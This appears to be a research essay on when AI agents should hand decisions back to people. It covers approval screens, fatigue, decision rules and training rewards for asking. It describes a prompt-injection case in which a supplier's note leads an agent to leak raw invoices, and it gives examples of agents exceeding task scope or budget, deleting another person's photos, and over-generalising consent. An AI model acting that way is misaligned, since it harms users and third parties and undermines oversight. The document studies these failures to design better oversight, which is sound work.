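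Article 14 covers knowledge and a real alternative fairly well. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time those people must have. A recruiter could understand the system, have the power to overrule it and still have to check 300 rejections a day. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but the Act sets no number comparable to the UN's 10 seconds.

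The item about overreliance is also weaker than it looks if a company meets it with a reminder. In the experiments described earlier, general warnings often made little difference to how people used AI advice.

### Showing the consequence of an action

Better screens can help with the knowledge condition. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests were unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The file name and the recipient both look fine.

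The researchers gave 20 people each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
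| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The reviewer had to compare this with the restriction themselves.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. With this layout, the share of unsafe requests people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

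The disruption to legitimate work looks small in the table, but it would grow if unsafe requests were rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people respond at the same rates. Compared with the short description, the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones, and each decision would take about twice as long. That could be worthwhile for confidential invoices, but not for renaming files. People might also read less carefully if nearly everything they saw was safe.

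The researchers separately tested software that used the same kind of records to block violations without asking anyone. With two agents facing malicious content, unauthorised actions fell from 110 in 240 runs to 13, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 214 to 206. The software could act without asking because the user had already stated the restriction. If the user has settled a question, enforcing the answer may work better than asking them again.

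### Approving each action, or deciding in advance

Yan's August 2026 experiment, the simulated day described earlier, compared three ways to divide up the decisions:

| How the decisions worked | Actions beyond the task that the arrangement blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved or denied every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model judged each action and passed doubtful ones to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
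| The person set standing rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The agent still did nearly all of its legitimate work, completing 94.1% of the required actions when people approved each one and 96.9% when the model judged first. Completion was also high with standing rules. Among the people Yan had assigned at random, it was 3.8 points higher with those rules than when people approved every action.

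The rules did worst at blocking overreach mainly because people usually chose "ask", which put off the decision. This is clearest for private data. Every attempt to read it went beyond the task, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But people were also more permissive when they had to decide on an actual action. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to a similar example before the simulation and then set the rule to "ask". They approved 24 of those actions.

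The model sent all seven actions that went beyond the task to the person, so a human approved every one that got through in that group. The eight prompts it removed were all for actions the task required. People with fewer prompts still approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who answered every prompt. That difference may be chance, but there is no sign that removing harmless prompts made people stricter. A day of 18 actions may be too short to show that benefit.

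A prompt can also offer more than yes and no. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that lets users choose which files an agent may attach to an email and who may receive them. In a test, 16 participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as a conventional "always allow", which covers every later use of the tool. This suggests that people will use a middle option if they have one, though it doesn't show that they chose well.

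### Rewriting a bad handback

"Run cleanup on /shared/old?", the question that cost the sister her photographs, fails almost every condition. Suppose her brother had asked the agent to free 50 GB, and the agent had wrapped the same question in a longer message. Each line could be better:

| Original line | Rewritten line |
|---|---|
| "Great news, I'm nearly done!" | "I've freed 38 GB of the 50 GB you wanted, and I need a decision before I go on." |
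| "Run cleanup on /shared/old?" | "The biggest folder left has about 4,000 photographs in it, from 2014 to 2024. Most came from your sister's account." |
| "This may affect some files." | "Deleting it would be permanent. I found no other copy on this drive, and I can't see whether she has one elsewhere." |
| "Reply YES to continue or NO to cancel." | "I can stop here, or delete 15 GB of films that you downloaded. I'd only delete the photographs if your sister agrees. Which would you like?" |
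| "I'll proceed in 60 seconds if I don't hear from you." | "I won't delete anything else until you answer." |
| "You are responsible for reviewing all changes." | (No replacement) |

The cheerful opening makes the question look like a formality, so the new version opens with how far the work has got and the fact that it has stopped. The brother may not remember what is in `/shared/old`, but he will recognise ten years of his sister's photographs. "This may affect some files" would fit any command, so the replacement separates what the agent checked from what it couldn't check.

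The line with the options changes most. The original offers only deleting the photographs or doing nothing, even though the films give the brother another way to get his 50 GB. The original also lets him approve a deletion that isn't his to approve. More information wouldn't fix that, so the rewritten line makes deleting the photographs depend on his sister's answer.

The 60-second deadline can be removed because waiting doesn't harm the folder. The final line can be removed too, since it wouldn't help him choose between the films and stopping.

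## When should an agent hand a decision back?

Even a well-written question, like the revised one about the photographs, takes some of the brother's time, and he would soon resent getting one for every folder. An agent therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking. Researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed.

### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to put something in their calendar. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If the probability was in between, it asked the user whether they wanted to schedule something.

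To find the cut-off points, Horvitz gave each response one score for when the user wants help and another for when they don't. The program weights the two scores by their probabilities and picks the response with the highest average. With some invented scores, it looks like this:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

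If there is a 50% chance that the user wants an appointment, acting scores 0.6 on average, doing nothing 0.7 and asking 0.85, so LookOut should ask. With the same scores for each outcome, asking is best whenever that chance is between about 29% and 86%.

The cut-offs depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require stronger evidence that the user wants one before opening it. A user in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to help, so it should act on weaker evidence. If the user ignored a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

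LookOut's mistakes did little harm, because the user could close the window. An agent that buys tickets also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. LookOut's designers could assume that a user who answered "yes" wanted an appointment, but people often answer an agent's prompts without taking in what they are approving.

### A simple rule

Suppose an agent is about to act on its best guess. It should ask first when

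p × L × d > c

where

- p is the chance that the agent's choice is not what the user wants
- L is the loss if it isn't
- d is the chance that the human puts it right when asked
- c is the cost of interrupting them.

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. The numbers below are illustrative, though two of the values for d are catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 0.136 overall and 0.05 after 50 or more prompts. Spotting a dangerous command is different from choosing a fare, so here those two values just represent a person who isn't paying much attention.

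In the Lisbon case, suppose there is a 20% chance that the user wouldn't want the €410 fare and would lose all of it. Suppose also that an interruption costs them €3 in time and annoyance. For comparison, suppose a routine purchase has a 5% chance of being wrong, with a loss of €100 if it is.

| | Attention of the user | Expected gain from asking | Worth €3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon fare | d = 0.9 | €73.80 | Yes |
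| Lisbon fare | d = 0.05 | €4.10 | Barely |
| Routine purchase | d = 0.9 | €4.50 | Yes |
| Routine purchase | d = 0.136 | €0.68 | No |

Asking is worthwhile for the Lisbon fare if the user would catch the problem at least about 4% of the time, but for the routine purchase they would have to catch it at least 60% of the time. So approval prompts are least worthwhile during a long series of small actions, when the user has stopped reading them, yet this is where agents tend to use them most.

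The agent has some influence over d through how it asks. Even a careful user can't correct the Lisbon booking if asked only "Shall I continue?", but might correct it nine times out of ten after reading the comparison of fares. If a question isn't worth asking as it stands, the agent should first try to improve it.

The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate p, so an overconfident agent will skip the questions it most needs to ask. For example, an agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 0.5% instead of 20% would calculate a gain of €1.85 and buy the ticket without asking.

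*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version of this calculation. The agent lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. It then considers the possible answers to each question it could ask, works out what it would do after each answer, and estimates how much better the result would be than if it acted now. It asks the question with the largest gain, provided that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and then repeats the process. A question has value only if some answer would change what the agent does. Asking whether someone prefers an aisle seat is pointless if only middle seats are left, however unsure the agent is about their preference.

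Dong and colleagues tested the method on several tasks. In one, an agent saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Others involved guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease and shopping online. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests used models from 2025, but they compared methods, so the age of the models matters less than it usually would.

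A bigger limitation is that the researchers set the stakes themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as identifying the correct animal. Nobody tells a booking agent how much it matters to the user if they miss an opening session, and an agent with that information would have much less need to ask.

### Two costs the rule leaves out

A needless question also makes the next one less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, which lowers d in the rule for later questions.

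The testers' catch rate was about 12 percentage points lower after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. If the prompts caused all of that decline, each one lowered the rate by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. That is a loss of about 20 cents on one later decision like the Lisbon fare. For someone who books travel for a whole office and has 20 such decisions ahead, it comes to about €4 per needless prompt, more than the interruption itself costs. The actual figure could be lower, since people's attention presumably recovers after a break.

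People also sometimes overturn a choice that was right. Let w be the chance of that happening and M the resulting loss. The agent should then ask when

p × L × d − (1 − p) × M × w > c

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a user who would have been happy with the €410 fare misreads the message and pays €150 more for the other one. That reduces the expected gain from asking by €6 (0.8 × €150 × 0.05). Asking an attentive user is still clearly worthwhile, with an expected gain of €67.80. For an inattentive user, the expected gain of €4.10 becomes a loss of €1.90, so they would be better off without the question even if answering it took no effort.

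The best evidence that people do this comes from a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had corrected these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could also search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers.

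In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but people and the AI were right on different statements. When the AI was unsure, putting the probability at 50%, people got 62% right, well above chance. When the AI was confident, with a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by copying its answer.

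The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on new participants:

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

It helped to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident. Showing people its estimate in the remaining cases made almost no difference, presumably because an uncertain estimate isn't much help to someone who is also unsure. People's main mistake was to trust their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

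The August 2026 version of the paper includes estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4% of the statements right when it could search the web. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o in 2024, and people may since have learned to defer more to a better model.

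This is a strong argument against asking people to confirm facts that an agent is justifiably sure of. But every statement in the experiment had a correct answer that didn't depend on who was judging it. In the Lisbon case, the journey time to the venue has such an answer, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on who is judging. The researchers had also checked the AI's confidence against thousands of known answers, which justified the weight it was given. An agent guessing at one person's wishes can rarely be checked in a similar way.

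### Asking early and working on

So far, asking has meant that the agent stops until the human answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, from October 2026, models a setting closer to ordinary work, in which several agents work for one person who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. While an agent waits, it can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. It can also keep looking for the answer itself, and withdraw the question if it finds it. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all have costs, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

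One result is that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner. Suppose an agent is choosing a supplier and doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager would accept. If it still has prices to compare, it should send the question now and compare them while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it should first check whether earlier orders contain the answer. With one set of costs, and an even chance that earlier orders contain the answer, the manager has to reply 75% of the time when the agent has other work and 50% of the time when it doesn't.

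Letting the agent withdraw a question has a similar effect, because it can ask without giving up the search. In the same example, this lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the manager answers more often. Asking more questions therefore doesn't necessarily make worse use of someone's time.

The best order for answering questions depends on what else is waiting. If an agent has one urgent question that it can probably answer from its records and a less urgent one that it probably can't, the human should take the urgent one first. But if a third question arrives that only the human can answer, the human should start with the less urgent one, because the agent will probably answer the urgent one in the meantime, leaving the human free for the third. An agent that sees only its own task can't work out this order, so the paper recommends coordinating the questions of all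 the agents that serve one person.

In 864 simulated cases, the average cost of the paper's method for doing this was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. Coordination matters when people are hard to reach, but in a smaller test with real language models, the method had no advantage over always asking when the human was always available and searching was expensive.

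The model's agents always wait for missing information instead of guessing, and the human's answers are always correct, so the model can't show whether a question is worth asking. It is more useful for deciding when to send one.

In the Lisbon case, the agent should ask as soon as it has found the two fares, then look up trains from the airport while it waits. It shouldn't book the hotel yet, because the number of nights depends on the answer. Interruptions are also more disruptive at some times of day than at others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks. The agent should therefore hold a question until the end of a meeting if it can wait.

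### What the formula misses

Some decisions belong to a person even when the expected loss from a wrong guess is tiny.

The clearest cases for handing a decision back are choices about values. Suppose a man asks an agent to arrange his mother's funeral, and the agent has to choose between burial and cremation. Family records might strongly suggest which he would choose. But no sensible figure in euros could measure the loss from a wrong choice, and estimating the chance that the agent will pick what he wants assumes that he already wants something. He may find out what he wants only by talking to his sister. If the agent books a cremation and he would have chosen one, it has guessed correctly, but he still hasn't made a decision that he would expect to make himself.

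The rule has a different problem when a decision affects someone other than the user. If L covers only the user's loss, the agent could delete the sister's photographs, because her brother, the user, would lose almost nothing. If L also included her loss, the agent would stop, but her brother still wouldn't be the right person to ask.

People seem to want an agent to ask first more when its action reaches someone else. In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, students' desire for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 out of 5 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. All 20 students mentioned the lack of a confirmation step when describing the email's risks. The task with the highest stakes, finding the right version of an assignment to hand in, scored lowest, probably because the agent only identified the file and the student could check it before submitting.

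Pochampally and colleagues call the students' unease about competent but unauthorised actions *delegation regret*. They suggest that it comes from actions that are irreversible and visible to other people, but acknowledge that the evidence can't separate those two features. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some students may have wanted a check because they didn't much like what the agent wrote. Still, a milder version appeared even when the action was harmless and easy to undo. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. Mentioning the file in the agent's report would have been enough in that case.

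Limits on authority should also hold when the agent is sure that the user would waive them. Suppose the user has a €600 budget and the agent finds a refundable €610 fare to Lisbon on a flight that lands at a much better time. The agent may be 99% certain that the user would pay the extra €10, and by the rule the question would hardly be worth asking. But people set a limit so that they don't have to rely on the agent's guesses. If it exceeds the limit whenever it is sure, they can no longer know how much it might spend. OpenAI's rule about staying within an agreed scope gives users the same protection.

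At work, the authority to make a decision may belong to someone other than the user. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports that 95% of participants surveyed at a workshop on AI agents in business said a human must always confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision. Examples from the paper's interviews included spending above a set limit, choosing a long-term supplier and anything that affects employees. If the employee using the agent lacks the authority to approve such a decision, the agent may have to ask a manager.

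### Decisions people want to keep

A person may also want to make a choice themselves even when the agent would choose better. A father who asks for help with his daughter's birthday present might feel that he had missed something if the agent simply bought one, even if it was perfect.

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults, asking how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do all of them. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (everything), travel scored highest, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support lowest, at 1.51. People who worried that handing over a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less of it, even after the researchers controlled for trust, expected savings and other factors.

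That effect was small, however. Each extra point of worry about fulfilment was associated with 0.08 points less delegation, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with 0.47 points more. Much of people's reluctance may therefore fade as they come to trust agents. People probably want to keep fewer decisions for their own sake than a general dislike of delegation would suggest, and these decisions differ from person to person. For example, one traveller may enjoy choosing restaurants, which another finds a chore. An agent can ask about that once and remember the answer.

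It is less clear how often people want the final say. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many participants would let an AI do most of the work but keep control of important decisions. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". When participants described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of answers included an explicit request for review, approval or a final say. Among workshop participants, whom researchers asked directly about critical decisions, the figure was 95%.

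The two groups and the questions were very different, but the gap is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask whether humans should stay in control. Almost everyone agrees that they should. Fewer people think of control when they imagine an agent doing their chores. They may think of it only after something happens, as with the students who had just watched an agent send an email in their name. In the survey, by contrast, communication was the area where people most often wanted the AI to do everything.

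### The case against asking

An agent can also be wrong to hand a decision back, most obviously when the user has asked it to decide. Someone who reads the comparison of fares and replies "you choose" has decided to leave the choice to the agent, and asking again would ignore that. The agent should pick a fare and give its reason in a sentence.

How much an instruction covers depends on what the person knew when they gave it. "Sort out my flights, I trust you" doesn't cover a risk of missing the opening session, because the user didn't know about that risk. One student in Pochampally and colleagues' study had told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused for a review in case something needed adding or removing. That is reasonable, since the student had never read the email. But people couldn't delegate to agents that treated every clear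 instruction as provisional. If the agent shows the person the draft when they give the instruction, it can take "send it" at face value.

Urgency is another reason to act first. If an agent that manages a house detects a burst pipe while the owner is on a plane, waiting for permission would ruin the floor. It should shut off the water and send a message. This is an easy case because the owner can turn the water back on. An urgent action that nobody can undo is harder, but there is often a smaller step that keeps the choice open. Some airlines let customers hold a fare for a day, so an agent could hold the last €560 seat and then ask. Horvitz similarly recommended in 1999 that an unsure program should do less but do it correctly. When his scheduling program LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week.

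The most serious objection to handing decisions back is that agents increasingly judge better than the people they ask. Anthropic's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and the fact-checking results also support this objection. Asking a tired developer whether a command is dangerous makes the outcome worse and gives everyone a false sense of security.

This objection is right about questions of fact, and agents should ask people fewer of them. It is weaker when the answer depends on what someone wants. An automatic check can establish that a command would erase a database, but only the owner can say whether they still need the data.

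An agent might eventually predict even people's own preferences better than they can. It could know from someone's calendar that they have missed two early meetings this year after leaving too little time for the journey, and that they were miserable both times. It should point this out and recommend the €560 fare. Some people will still take the €410 fare and regret it, but most adults would expect to be free to make that mistake when €150 and a conference session are at stake.

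Applied to particular cases, these considerations lead to the following verdicts:

| Case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Two fares fit the budget, and the cheap one risks missing the opening | Explain the risk and ask |
| The user has read about both fares and says "you choose" | Choose, and give the reason |
| A better fare costs €10 more than the limit | Ask, however likely a yes is |
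| Aisle or window, with free changes later | Choose, and mention it |
| An email to a professor that the user hasn't read | Show the draft before sending |
| A folder of someone else's photographs | Leave it alone unless the owner agrees |
| A command that may be dangerous | Run an automatic check first, and ask only about what the user wants |
| A burst pipe while the owner is away | Shut off the water, then tell the owner |
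| A present for the user's daughter | Suggest a few, and let the user pick |

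## How could training tie handbacks to real decision points?

Nobody can specify in advance what an agent should do in every case, so the agent has to learn when to hand a decision back. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If graders reward the phrase "the decision is yours", the model will learn to say it whether or not the user has a real decision to make.

### Where stock phrases come from

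Much of an assistant's training consists of comparisons, in which people, or models standing in for them, choose between two answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Suppose two answers about leaving a job are identical except that one ends with "Ultimately, the decision is yours." Some raters will choose that one because it sounds careful, and the rest will pick either. Over thousands of comparisons, raters choose the answer with that line slightly more often, so training rewards the line even though no rater asked whether it fitted the case. The model can also add the line without softening the firm recommendation above it. A written rule such as "remind users to check important information" has the same effect if the grader only looks for the reminder.

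This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and some evidence suggests the opposite. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Both tendencies could exist together, since an answer can recommend something firmly and still include a stock line about the user's choice, which is roughly what HumanAgencyBench found.

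Most tests give no credit for stopping to ask. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because graders reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. One of them, SWE-bench, checks only whether an agent's code passes a set of tests, so an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted would score the same as one whose code failed.

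Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% confident would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

Their formal model leaves out ambiguous requests, where an answer is wrong only because the user meant something else. An agent that buys the wrong Lisbon fare has made that sort of mistake. But the same incentive applies, since a test that accepts only one fare and gives no credit for asking a question rewards the agent for guessing.

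The paper also notes that developers can stop a model from opening every answer with "Certainly" by adding a single test for it, because dropping the word barely affects the model's other scores. A stock disclaimer is probably as easy to remove, which would fit how quickly medical disclaimers disappeared. Good handbacks are harder to add, because an agent that stops to ask scores lower on most of the tests that developers care about.

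### What to pay for a question

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, 10 of which contain a real decision point. A grader gives it +1 for each handback that was needed, −0.2 for each needless one and −2 for each decision point it missed. The agent scores 0 for carrying on when there was nothing to ask.

*Precision* is the share of the agent's handbacks that were needed, and *recall* is the share of decision points at which it handed the decision back. *F1* combines them into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here is how five agents would do:

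| Agent | Handbacks | Needed ones | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | −8 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | – | −20 |
| Selective | 12 | 9 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| Cautious | 30 | 10 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 | 6 |
| Reluctant | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 | −2 |

The selective agent earns 9 points for its needed handbacks, loses 0.6 for three needless ones and loses 2 for the decision point it missed. If needless handbacks carried no penalty, the selective agent would score 7 and the agent that always asks would score 10. Training would then produce an agent that asks about everything, and its handbacks would be as uninformative as a disclaimer.

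F1 ranks the reluctant agent well above the cautious one, even though the reluctant agent scores 8 points lower because it missed four decisions. F1 doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. It is useful for comparing models, but a developer who trained on it alone might get an agent that asks too rarely about high-stakes decisions.

With these numbers, asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of a real decision point is above about 6%. The chance in the example is 10%, so an agent that can't tell the tasks apart scores higher by always asking than by never asking. If the penalty for a needless handback rose above a third of a point, never asking would score higher. At half a point, the selective agent would still score 5.5. The right penalty also varies from hour to hour because, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* stresses, questions compete for one person's attention.

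### Learning to defer

The idea of training models to pass some cases to humans predates AI agents. Earlier systems received a fixed penalty for declining to answer, regardless of who had to answer instead. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) replaced that penalty with one based on the expected mistakes of the person taking over. A model that is 70% sure should pass a case to a doctor who gets such cases right 90% of the time, but keep it if the doctor is right only 60% of the time.

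In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) added "defer" to a model's list of possible answers and trained it on examples that recorded both the correct answer and an expert's answer. Training always raises the probability of the correct answer, and when the expert was right, it also raises the probability of "defer". The model gradually learns which kinds of cases the expert handles well.

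An agent can make a similar calculation while it works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and calls a stronger model when the expected benefit justifies it. This depends on an accurate estimate, so a model that is wrongly confident that it will succeed won't call the stronger one.

These methods suit questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. They fit the Lisbon fares badly, because there is no correct answer to compare with the user's. If whatever the user chooses counts as right, deferring is always correct, and the model learns to do it every time unless training penalises interruptions. Learning to defer can therefore teach an agent which facts to leave to a human, but someone still has to label which choices belong to the human.

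### Rewarding a question when the answer matters

Reinforcement learning lets a model try things and strengthens whatever earns a reward. Training can discourage pointless questions by rewarding a question only if the reply changes what the model does. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which studies questions about pictures that lack context, includes a reward of +0.5 when the reply changes the final answer and −0.3 when it doesn't.

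On that part of the reward alone, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a change is above 37.5%. In the Lisbon example, the chance that the user would reject the €410 fare was 20%, so an agent trained this way would learn to buy it without asking. If the man arranging his mother's funeral was likely to confirm the agent's guess, it would learn not to ask him either. A better reward would use Dong and colleagues' calculation for choosing questions, and check whether *some* plausible reply would have changed the action and how much would have been at stake.

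Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a more gradual measure. After the user replies, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply and once with the reply blanked out:

reward = 0.3 × (log probability with the reply − log probability without it)

A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 80% earns about 0.42. One that raises it from 50% to 60% earns about 0.05, so mere confirmation still gets some credit. The copy that scores the questions has to stay fixed, because when the model being trained scored its own questions, it ended up asking on only 23% of ambiguous queries.

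That reward teaches the model what to ask. To teach it when to ask, Li and colleagues add 0.3 for asking on an ambiguous query, and subtract 0.3 for staying silent on an ambiguous one or asking on a clear one. They tested several versions of a small model on questions about financial tables:

| Version | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
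| Prompted to ask or answer | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Trained to imitate good dialogues | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reward for what to ask only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Reward for when to ask only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The prompted model asked unnecessary questions more often, and its questions could also be useless. In one example, a table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. The prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", got back a rephrased version of the original question and answered incorrectly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

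Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, about 39% of the trained model's questions would be necessary. Most interruptions can therefore waste the user's time even when recall is high and the false alarm rate is modest.

In a larger experiment, reported in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took software and database tasks that strong models could solve and added three to five *blockers* to each. A blocker is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that the agent can't resolve by itself, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of +0.3 for each question about a real blocker and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a new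 question raises the model's expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one.

Precision, recall and task success all rose on tasks the model had not seen. Training on database tasks also improved the questions it asked on software tasks, and vice versa. This is the most encouraging result here, because merely memorising phrases about databases would have done little to improve the model's questions about code.

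It is less clear that developers need reinforcement learning. *AgentAsk* (2025) argues for it on the grounds that imitation can't teach a model when *not* to ask, and the imitating model in the table above never asked. But in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), where a model has to work out which thing a speaker is referring to, imitation did better than one reinforcement-learning method on cases that needed two or three questions. Before training, the model in that study asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question, didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones, and would have scored higher if it had never asked.

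Developers can reward abstention in the same way. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the balance between more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Choosing that size is complicated by how people react to abstentions. The abstentions that Wolczynski and colleagues tested made self-rated experts more receptive to later advice, but did not do so for other users.

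### Labels from what users do

All these methods need someone to identify which cases contained a decision point, and users' everyday reactions offer clues. If an agent chooses a hotel without asking and the user cancels it ten minutes later, the agent probably missed a decision point. If it asks about a file name and the user replies "don't care", the question was probably unnecessary. A developer could collect reactions like these, including corrections, rejections and reversals, and train the agent to ask in cases like the hotel booking and proceed without asking in cases like the file name.

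Training on user reversals would miss mistakes that users can't undo. They cancel the refundable hotel, but the nonrefundable €410 ticket stays in the records as a completed booking with no complaint. The model would therefore get the most warnings about the mistakes that matter least. Asking a sample of users afterwards "Should I have checked with you first?" would catch some of the mistakes they couldn't reverse.

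Approvals are worse training labels than corrections. If a developer treated each approval by Anthropic's paid testers as evidence that the prompt was unnecessary, the agent would learn that it can run most dangerous commands without asking. Weighting each answer by how long the person looked at the prompt might help a little. Using only answers from reviewers who also catch planted errors would be safer.

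Even a sincere answer can mislead if the agent generalises too far. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes this in an agent that keeps notes between sessions. A user asked it to delete a file they had added to their own test machine that morning, and when the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied "just do it". The agent saved a note that this user didn't want to approve things, "even for irreversible actions", which the user had never said. A model trained on the same exchange could draw the same conclusion, and would apply it to every user.

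### Training on reasons

Developers can also start from written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and those comparisons replaced human ratings of harmlessness.

The effect of training depends on what the principle requires. "Remind users that they are responsible for their decisions" would lead the agent to add a stock reminder to every answer. With "If the next step depends on a risk the user hasn't heard about, describe it and wait, because only they can accept it", the grader can check what the risk was, whether the user already knew about it and whether the agent waited, so a stock reminder about a grocery order would fail.

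Some evidence suggests that models could use such a principle. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy settled whether to act, and they followed it with 97% to 100% balanced accuracy. The same models did much worse when they had to judge for themselves. But Pochampally showed the models the rules instead of training on them, and rules are easiest to follow when they specify exactly which cases they cover. No experiment appears to have tested whether training on reasons improves handbacks more than training on examples.

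### Take the decision away and see what happens

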